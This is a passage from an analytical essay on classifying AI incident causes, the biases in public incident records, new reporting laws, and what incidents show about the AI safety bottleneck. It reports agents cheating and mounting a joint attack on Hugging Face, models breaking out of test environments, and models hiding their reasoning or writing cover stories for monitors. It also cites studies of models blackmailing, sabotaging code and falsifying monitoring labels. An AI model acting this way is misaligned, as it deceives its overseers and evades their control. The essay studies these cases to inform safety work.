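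Kumar and colleagues report this kind of range for a different question. Real harm occurred in 33% of the records in which they judged that an agent had acted, or between 27% and 42% depending on how they treated disputed cases. The range for skipped practices would be much wider. If four in five answers were unknown, as they are in the registry for how controls performed, the lowest and highest possible shares would be 80 percentage points apart.

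Coding a small sample of incidents thoroughly would be more useful than coding thousands from news reports. With a random sample of 100, researchers could estimate the share of incidents with a given cause to within about 10 percentage points, if they could classify every case. They would have to search court filings, old research and company documents for each case, and ask the developers for records. The sample would still represent only the database it was drawn from, whose entries are not typical of all AI failures.

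### Whether two coders would agree

A codebook is of little use if two careful people use it to code the same documents differently. The simplest check is the percentage of cases they agree on, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for this.

Suppose two coders each sort 100 causes and both label 60 as skipped practices and 40 as something else. They agree that 48 are skipped practices and that 28 are not, so they agree on 76%. If they had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, both would have chosen "skipped practice" in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of cases, and both would have chosen the other label in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Chance agreement is therefore 52%. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

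κ = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By a common convention, 0.5 counts as moderate.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. Two coders who each enter "cannot tell" 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17. A high kappa doesn't prove that the answers are right, because two coders who read the same misleading article can make the same mistake.

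Few existing collections can report an agreement statistic for their causal labels. CSET's procedure is suitable for producing one because two annotators classify each incident independently before a review, as the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page explains. In the Agent Incident Registry, a second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to publish an agreement statistic. Popchanovska and colleagues, who used a program to assign labels, checked 300 texts by hand and judged its accuracy by discussion among themselves. They also found that rewording the program's instructions changed the share of each label by only 1–3%, which shows that the program was stable but not that it was correct.

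### Language models as coders

Thousands of incidents are too many for experts to read closely, so most large projects now use language models. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented the program behind MIT's tracker as a proof of concept. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested eight models against two human experts on ten incidents.

The two experts often disagreed. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. On the causal taxonomy, every model exceeded the level of agreement between the experts, but on the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the experts' joint answer less often than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement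 on all five scales. It also gave the same answer on 94% of repeated runs, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

These results are encouraging, but two of the researchers' choices make the models look better. The researchers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which they measured the improvement. They also compared each model with the answer the experts had agreed on after discussion, but compared the experts only with each other. Suppose two experts disagree on four incidents out of ten, and the final answer sides with each of them twice. They agree with each other on 60% of the incidents, but each agrees with the final answer on 80%. A model that agrees with the final answer on 70% would then score above the 60% "human level" but below both experts' 80%.

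Rao and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-4o, on a larger set. It chose the same risk category as human coders, out of seven, for 83% of the entries in MIT's repository. Newer models would probably do better, but choosing a risk category is much easier than deciding whether a developer skipped a measure. The category is usually clear from the text, whereas news reports often leave out a developer's tests and internal warnings.

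A model that only classifies reports will often have to answer "cannot tell". Models could help more by searching for evidence. An agent could search years of papers, release notes and court filings for the earliest description of a failure, and return the date and exact quotation for a person to check. This check is important because a model trained after a famous incident probably saw accounts of the outcome in training, and may mistake a vague early remark for a clear warning.

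## Why the public record is skewed

Even if coders labelled every recorded incident correctly, their totals could misrepresent AI failures as a whole, because some kinds of failure are more likely than others to be recorded (a selection effect). Before coders can classify a failure as a skipped practice or as missing knowledge, it has to happen in a deployed system, and somebody has to notice it, publish it and explain its cause. Each of these steps excludes some kinds of failure more than others.

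### The four filters

Failures caused by skipped practices are probably more likely to reach the public than failures caused by missing knowledge. A developer that runs the usual tests finds many familiar faults before release, so the familiar faults that reach the public tend to come from developers that left a test out. Unfamiliar behaviour often appears first in the most capable models, which companies may use internally before release, so the public may not see it. The difference may be small, because an unknown failure mode can also reach the public if nobody has written a test for it.

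People notice a failure more easily when they know what to look for, because developers can set alarms for familiar faults but someone has to find an unknown one by chance. Grok's praise of Hitler was public and obviously wrong, so people noticed within hours, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 break-in. Sidhu and colleagues add that developers may be unable to detect harm spread thinly over many people, and then depend on reports from those affected. If a chatbot made a million users slightly worse at judging their own ideas, perhaps nobody would ever report it.

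Incidents caused by skipped practices are more likely to become public because they leave evidence. There may be an email that rejects a test, or an employee who objected at the time and later talks to a reporter. Lawsuits also expose these cases, because plaintiffs' lawyers look for something the company did wrong and have little reason to take a case without it. Novelty favours incidents caused by missing knowledge, since agents that organise a joint attack make a better news story than a chatbot that invents another fact. Companies also differ in how much they disclose, and Kumar and colleagues warn that vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in their registry, so an open company can look more accident-prone than a secretive one.

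The explanation filter probably favours skipped practices most. OpenAI said within days that it had no release test for sycophancy, but it called its account of how training produced the flattery an early assessment. After almost four years, there is still no public explanation of the role of training in Bing Chat's hostility. Coders have to record such causes as "cannot tell", which excludes them from the percentages.

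### How the filters change the percentages

Suppose deployed systems fail 1,000 times, and skipped practices cause 400 of those failures. Suppose also that people notice and explain these 400 more often than the rest, and that the opposing effects on publication cancel out.

| Cause | Noticed | Published, if noticed | Explained, if published | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped practice | 75% | 50% | 80% | 30% |
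| Anything else | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The record then holds 120 skipped-practice cases and 60 others. Skipped practices appear to cause 67% of failures, although they really cause 40%.

The general formula uses *s* for the true share of skipped practices, *p* for the chance that such a case is recorded and explained, and *q* for the same chance for all other cases:

observed share = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*)

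Only the ratio of *p* to *q* matters. If the chances were 3% and 1%, the record would be a tenth of the size and would still show 67%, so collecting more incidents in the same way does not correct the error. With the true share fixed at 40%, other chances give these results:

| Chance for skipped practices (*p*) | Chance for the rest (*q*) | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 20% | 50% |
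| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 30% | 18% |

The distortion disappears when the two chances are equal and reverses when the other cases are more likely to be recorded and explained. A reader who doesn't know the ratio of the two chances can therefore learn little from an observed share of 67%. The true share would be 40% if cases of skipped practices were three times as likely as other cases to be recorded and explained, but 86% if they were a third as likely.

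### Biases in the other direction

Companies prefer to call their failures unforeseeable because that protects their reputation and helps them in court. Microsoft argued this about Bing Chat, and OpenAI blamed "unforeseeable use" in the Raine case. Such claims can change a case's label, though the case stays in the record. If coders accepted the company's account in a third of the 120 skipped-practice cases above, only 80 of the 180 recorded cases, or 44%, would keep that label. This is close to the true 40% only because two errors happen to cancel out.

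News interest in novel behaviour can have a similar effect. If reporters published every noticed failure in the "anything else" row, instead of half of them, that row's overall chance of publication would rise to 20% and the observed share of skipped practices would fall to 50%. But novelty mainly increases coverage of unknown failure modes. Chatbots state falsehoods so often that most examples of this known but unsolved problem are no longer news. The record may therefore contain too many surprising failures and too few routine ones that nobody knows how to prevent.

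Without measurements of *p* and *q*, the net direction of the skew is a matter of judgement. Collections that rely on lawsuits and postmortems probably overstate skipped practices, because a missing test is easier to prove than a gap in knowledge. Collections of news articles probably overstate them less, because a reporter can cover a strange event without knowing its cause.

### Prevented failures and repeated ones

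When a known practice prevents a failure, the failure never enters the public record. Suppose that 1,000 new models each contain a fault that a standard test would catch, and that 950 developers run the test and fix the fault. The public sees 50 incidents in which the test was skipped and may conclude that developers neglect testing, although 95% of them ran the test. The 950 successes are the best evidence that the test works, but they are not recorded. Kumar and colleagues observe the same gap in their registry, where "controls that hold are seldom reported".

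This also affects trends. If 50 incidents come from skipped practices and 50 from missing knowledge, skipped practices account for half of the total. Once 99% of developers run the test, only 10 skipped-practice incidents remain, and their share falls to 17%. AI would seem to have run into harder problems, even though the only change was that more developers ran the test.

Repetition also skews the record, because once somebody has published a failure mode, later cases no longer count as unknown. Suppose researchers describe 20 new failure modes, each after its first incident, and each mode then causes nine more incidents. Only 20 of the 200 incidents, or 10%, would count as unknown failure modes, although all 200 belong to types that were unknown at first. Counting types of failure as well as incidents would show both facts.

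### Evidence of under-reporting

The 2026 break-ins show how much the public record can depend on one disclosure. Anthropic searched its test runs, and Google announced its models' break-ins, only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Without that disclosure, the public might still not know about some of these incidents.

Complaints from users may also stay with companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with products told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26%, and a government agency only 10%. If chatbot users behave similarly, developers hold far more reports of harm than any public body. The complaint about Sydney fits this pattern, since it was posted on Microsoft's support forum.

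The number of AI incidents missing from the public record is hard to estimate. Statisticians can sometimes estimate such a number by comparing two independent lists. If one list has 100 incidents, the other has 80 and they share 20, then the first list includes a quarter of the incidents on the second, which suggests a total of about 400. The method fails if the lists draw on the same news stories. If shared sources raised the overlap to 40, the estimate would drop to 200 even though the real number hadn't changed. Kumar and colleagues found duplicates among their records, but point out that these can't be used to estimate how many events went undisclosed, because their sources overlap and are not a random sample. American aviation is better documented. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the regulator receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

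A few active publishers can also change the share of records that involve real harm. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 336 records describe actions by agents built on generative AI, and 24% of them involved real harm. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336. Without the ten largest sources, the share rises to 40%. Neither figure measures how dangerous agents are, because the registry doesn't count agents that worked without trouble.

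### What aviation learned from near misses

Most safety incidents harm nobody, so a record limited to serious harm leaves out most of the incidents an industry could learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected such reports in the United States since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, handed the system to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes details that would identify the person reporting, and the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports, which have revealed hazards that other sources had missed.

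The system makes it much easier for near misses to be noticed and published. A pilot can report a confusing chart before it causes a crash, when there is no victim, lawsuit or news story. An AI engineer could likewise report that agents had tried and failed to leave a sandbox, which would also record a safeguard that worked. But voluntary reports still depend on what people choose to submit. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says its reports cannot show how often incidents happen, so a similar reporting system for AI would be better at finding unknown failure modes than at measuring what share of incidents they account for.

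The model does not always work in other industries. American railways copied it, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of 800 companies took part and some later withdrew. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate more readily, because they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical data. Individuals may also fear reprisals, even when reporting is anonymous. But few companies build the most capable AI models, so a system could cover much of the field with a handful of participants.

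### What the new laws require

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that require developers to report some incidents.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2026, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
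| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | August 2025, enforced since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

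The current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires a company to investigate after it reports an incident. The company must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article formally took effect in August 2026 but covers only high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying those systems, so Article 73 will have little practical effect until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

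The duty in Article 55 matters more for the chatbots and agents in the well-documented cases, because it covers the general-purpose models behind them if those models pose systemic risk. It is also the most likely to reveal causes. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies may choose to follow, requires a root cause analysis that includes any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. It also calls for patterns connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Neither has to be in the first report, but both belong in the final one, due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

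California's definition is much narrower. Sidhu and colleagues explain that theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The flattering GPT-4o update and Grok's antisemitic posts would not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if OpenAI's agents had used deception of that kind.

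Such conditions can let companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem with American state data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Under these exemptions, companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo on the planned amendments, under which the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred. A company that investigates slowly would therefore also report late. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the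 state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a "large" developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's reports will also contain little about causes. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could supply this without mentioning a test it had skipped. Members of the public can also report incidents, which may bring in cases that the developer missed or preferred not to disclose.

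Even under the European code, a company could describe every safeguard that failed and leave out one it never installed. The code does call for companies to keep records of their key decisions about systemic risk, which the EU's AI Office can request. These could show that managers had considered a measure and rejected it. But the code's publication rules cover only summaries of companies' safety frameworks and model reports, so outside researchers may never see the evidence needed to classify the incident.

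## What incidents can show about the bottleneck in AI safety

For now, the well-documented cases are the best evidence on what is holding AI safety back, though new reporting laws may produce a fuller record. The table below lists the labels for the cases' main causes.

| Case | Cause | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Complaints from India not followed up | Skipped practice | Moderate |
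| Bing Chat, 2023 | No turn limit | Skipped practice | Weak |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | The model's hostility | Known but unsolved problem | Weak |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | No release test for sycophancy | Skipped practice | Strong |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Sycophancy itself | Known but unsolved problem | Strong |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Interaction between changes | Unknown failure mode | Weak |
| Grok, February and May 2025 | Review that staff could bypass | Skipped practice | Moderate |
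| Grok, July 2025 | Untested text reached the public account | Skipped practice | Moderate |
| Grok, July 2025 | Permission to offend | Deliberate choice | Strong |
| Grok, July 2025 | Provocation that turned into extremism | Known but unsolved problem | Weak |
| Grok images, 2026 | No block on sexualised images of real people | Skipped practice | Moderate |
| Suicide-linked chats | No tests of long conversations | Skipped practice | Moderate |
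| Suicide-linked chats | No parental controls | Skipped practice | Strong that they were feasible, weak that they would have helped |
| Suicide-linked chats | No session limits, milder alerts or human review | Skipped practice | Weak |
| Suicide-linked chats | Safeguards that weaken over time | Known but unsolved problem | Moderate |
| Suicide-linked chats | Rules against quitting such chats and against police referrals | Deliberate choice | Strong |
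| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | No rule to stop the run, monitor off, shared service | Skipped practice | Moderate |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Cheating by agents | Known but unsolved problem | Strong |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Joint attack by about 700 agents | Unknown failure mode | Moderate |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Training for persistence | Deliberate choice | Strong |
| Anthropic's break-ins, 2026 | Internet connection not checked | Skipped practice | Moderate |
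| Anthropic's break-ins, 2026 | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Known but unsolved problem | Moderate |

Of the 22 causes, 11 are skipped practices, eight are missing knowledge and three are deliberate choices. Leaving out the five causes with only weak evidence barely changes the share of skipped practices, which is then 9 of 17. But these counts depend on how finely an investigator divides the causes, so counting cases is safer. All eight cases include a skipped practice, and six also include missing knowledge.

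### Two arguments from the same cases

A bottleneck is the constraint whose removal would lower the risk most. People who think the bottleneck is companies' unwillingness to use known measures can argue from incidents in three steps:

1. Most incidents trace to skipped practices.
2. The mix of causes behind future serious harm will resemble the mix behind past incidents.
3. Effort should go where most of the causes lie.

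If all three statements are true, campaigners, regulators and funders should concentrate on getting companies to act. The opposing argument keeps the last two statements but replaces the first with the claim that most incidents involve behaviour nobody knew how to prevent reliably, which is true of six of the eight cases. It concludes that missing knowledge is the bottleneck and research should be the priority. Both arguments start from a correct count but reach opposite conclusions, so the reasoning they share must be flawed.

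Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, attribute the Hugging Face attack to conventional failures of safeguards and see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled its agents. By their dates, 64 days passed between the first warning inside the company and the day it found a last copy of the model still running. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that many security practitioners share this view of the attack. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

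Hubinger is the clearest advocate of the opposite view. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns* that Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track to get one. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman.

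Several insiders blame both missing knowledge and skipped practices. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted those comments, accused Anthropic's staff of understanding the danger and racing anyway. Some researchers think the technical problem is close to manageable. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current methods seemed likely to be enough. David Dalrymple, of a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

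Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic could probably manage safety if it mainly requires well-run operations and people who care about the future, but that the outlook is grim for every developer if the problems go well beyond that.

### Incidents with more than one remedy

The claim that most incidents trace to skipped practices sounds as if it leaves less than half for missing knowledge, but one incident can have two remedies. Suppose that known practice would have averted seven of ten incidents and better knowledge would have averted six:

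| What would have averted the incident | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Only known practice | 3 |
| Only better knowledge | 2 |
| Either one | 4 |
| Neither | 1 |

Those who blame skipped practices can truthfully claim 70% of the incidents, and those who blame missing knowledge can claim 60%. The shares add up to 130% because both sides count the four incidents in the third row. If each remedy gets half the credit for those four, known practice gets five incidents and better knowledge gets four, which doesn't clearly favour either side. The one incident that neither remedy would have averted might have been a deliberate choice, since a test or a discovery won't stop a developer that wants the behaviour.

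The number of incidents each remedy can avert also depends on which comes first. If companies first apply every known practice, better knowledge can avert only two more incidents, although it would have averted six by itself. If better knowledge comes first, applying known practices can avert only three more.

The Hugging Face attack belongs in the third row. Kapoor and Narayanan write that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it, but they deny that this makes controlling agents a solved problem. They are more careful than Nguyen and colleagues, who argue that a model's outputs simply result from human processes and decisions. That is true of every AI incident, so it can't distinguish the ones engineers knew how to prevent from the rest. It works better as an argument about liability, their main concern, because a company can owe compensation even for harm that no one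 knew how to prevent.

The definition of a root cause also biases investigations towards skipped practices, because investigators stop at a cause that somebody could have changed. A developer can add a missing test but can't simply remove a tendency that nobody understands. Investigators will therefore often name the missing test as the root cause even when the tendency was just as necessary for the harm. The public record probably has the same bias wherever it relies on lawsuits and postmortems.

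So the first statement is true of the well-documented cases only in the sense that a known practice would probably have helped. This doesn't show that better knowledge would have helped less.

### Whether future harm will have the same causes

Counting incidents gives a rude chatbot the same weight as a break-in. Suppose 90 of 100 incidents come from skipped practices and do $1 million of damage each, while the other ten come from missing knowledge and do $50 million each. Skipped practices would then cause 90% of the incidents but only about 15% of the damage.

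More capable models may make the incident count even less informative. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say their more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, though the lapses can have more severe consequences. If a new generation fails half as often but each failure does five times the damage, total damage rises to two and a half times its previous level even though the count halves.

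It is also uncertain whether systems more capable than their overseers will fail as chatbots do. Most of the skipped practices in the table depend on a person or a program recognising bad behaviour, as when a tester notices flattery or a monitor flags an agent's plan. These practices become less useful if a model can hide what it is doing.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) suggests that this has begun. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates said unreleased models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers have found no technical solution for the most advanced models. Some models have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expects models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully".

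Some of the sources think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills that they fear executives will choose profit over safety, so both sides of the argument can cite the article. OpenAI replied that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may hold back even when that is costly, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

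This testimony is important because the sources know about models that outsiders cannot examine. But the sources are anonymous and the companies have not published the tests, so outsiders cannot check whether staff had applied every known control before concluding that control was failing.

Published measurements support part of the account. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The practice OpenAI skipped before the Hugging Face attack was running a monitor that reads such reasoning. If models write down less of what they are thinking, the same monitor will catch less, and a similar attack in a few years could result from missing knowledge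 instead of a skipped practice. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, which might catch some of what a monitor of written reasoning would miss.

Better training could make up for weaker monitoring, but only if its effects carry over to situations the trainers did not foresee. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic by giving older models fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

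The obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, cut the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set brought it down to about 1%. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so a developer that trains this way can improve the model's score without making it much safer.

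A less similar set of examples, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, worked better. The researchers got the same improvement from 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations as from 85 million tokens of lookalike dilemmas, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs behaving well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

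Later evidence is less encouraging. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

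These findings are compatible, because a few kinds of training can carry over well even if most do not. Kutasov and colleagues showed that research can turn an unsolved problem into a usable practice within about a year. But they used models far weaker than the ones that worry Mills's sources, so the result is only modest evidence about systems that can outwit the people checking them.

The answer therefore depends more on how closely a reader expects the future to resemble the past than on the exact count of past incidents. Suppose skipped practices caused 70% of past harm, but would cause 20% of future harm if much more capable systems fail in new ways. Someone who is 80% confident that the future will resemble the past should expect skipped practices to cause 60% of future harm, while someone who is 30% confident should expect 35%. If a recount lowered the past figure from 70% to 60%,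 the first person's estimate would fall by eight points.

### Where the next unit of effort does most good

Even a perfect forecast of causes would not show where to spend money, because that also depends on how many incidents the money would prevent. Suppose that 70 of next year's 100 incidents will come from skipped practices and 30 from missing knowledge. Suppose also that another $10 million of inspections would prevent 5% of the incidents from skipped practices, or 3.5 incidents. If $10 million of research would prevent 20% of the incidents from missing knowledge, or six incidents, research is the better investment, although it addresses fewer than half as many incidents. If research would prevent only 10%, or three incidents, inspections are better.

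Nobody has measured these effects for AI safety. Kapoor and Narayanan think extra spending is likely to achieve more if it goes to control, which limits and monitors what agents can do whatever their aims, than if it goes to alignment. They want investment in better ways to control more capable agents, in turning existing research into usable tools, and in organisational changes that ensure companies adopt those tools. This programme doesn't fit either of the opposing arguments, because it requires both new knowledge and more willingness to use existing knowledge.

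Missing knowledge and skipped practices are connected, because companies are less likely to skip a safety measure when research has produced a usable, inexpensive tool for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build AI agents that do alignment research. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and tried to improve its scores on safety tests without making it less capable. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures in the study, including sycophancy and deception, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours to work on the same tests.

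If such agents become routine, a company could no longer blame a lack of staff for failing to train against sycophancy. But the approach only works on failures that somebody can already measure. It could not have targeted the joint attack by OpenAI's agents before anybody had described such an attack.

How much is known about AI safety can also depend on whether companies are willing to support the research. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team assigned to solve alignment for superhuman AI. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes the New Yorker's finding that four people who worked on or closely with the team put the real share at 1–2%. Researchers believed the company was keeping its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. The company dissolved the team the following year. The episode shows how a problem can stay unsolved partly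 because a company does not fund the research, though more computing power might not have produced a solution.

An older essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, makes a similar point about the whole field. It describes the hardest parts of alignment as technical, but a major reason it gives for pessimism is that almost nobody seemed to be working on the most central ones. An investigator who traces an incident to an unsolved problem could therefore also ask why it is unsolved, and the answer may be how research was funded.

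Incidents can increase both knowledge and the willingness to act on it. OpenAI found that when it improved a model's results on tests built from real failures, the model also behaved more safely in use. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had started a broader shift in how the labs think about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity dangers, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

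Pressure on one company may achieve little if a rival takes its place. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. A few days before the department acted, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility. Rules that bind every developer would avoid this problem, so work on law may achieve more than the same effort to persuade a single company.

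### What should change a reasonable person's mind

New incidents should change a person's mind only if they are more likely under one view than the other. The example below starts with a reader who gives a 50% probability to the claim that known measures, fully applied, would remove most of the serious risk from AI over the next few years. The percentages are rough judgements, and readers can substitute their own.

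| Pattern of incidents | Chance of seeing it if known measures are enough | Chance if they are not | Reader's new probability that they are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another incident that includes a skipped practice | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Developers that apply every known measure have far fewer serious incidents over several generations of models | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Remedies that worked on one generation fail on the next at several companies | 15% | 45% | 25% |
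| Agents escape and do serious harm although outside auditors had confirmed isolation, monitoring and stop rules | 5% | 30% | 14% |

Another incident caused by a skipped practice raises the reader's probability by only five points, because hurried companies will skip practices whether or not the remaining problems are hard. Eight such incidents would raise it to 81% if they were independent, but the eight in the table are not, since they involve four developers in the same race. If they carry as much information as two independent incidents, the probability rises to only 59%, and the skew of the record is a reason to raise it less than that.

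A single escape from an audited developer would have a much larger effect, but none is on record. The closest case may be a set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Axios reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The institute has no product to sell, so commercial competition can't explain how it ran the tests. It may still have skipped a precaution, and it deliberately gave at least one model internet access.

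Incidents have already changed some experts' minds. Kapoor and Narayanan, who have long been sceptical of catastrophic predictions, write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. That should make them more worried about whether companies are willing to use known safety practices. They also underestimated how quickly AI would improve in areas such as cybersecurity, which should make them more worried about gaps in safety knowledge. They still think control can keep up with capability, partly because the agents' misbehaviour was discovered while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

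Escape rates would be more informative than a list of incidents. Suppose developers that apply every known control have two escapes per million test runs and other developers have 20, so the controls appear to prevent 90% of escapes. If the rates for the next generation of models are 10 and 25, the controls appear to prevent only 60%. That drop would be strong evidence of a growing gap in knowledge, even if careless developers still caused most of the incidents in the news. The comparison would have to account for differences in how capable the models are and how demanding the tests are. Companies would also have to publish how many runs they checked and how many escapes they found, including harmless ones, much as Anthropic did when it searched its own records.
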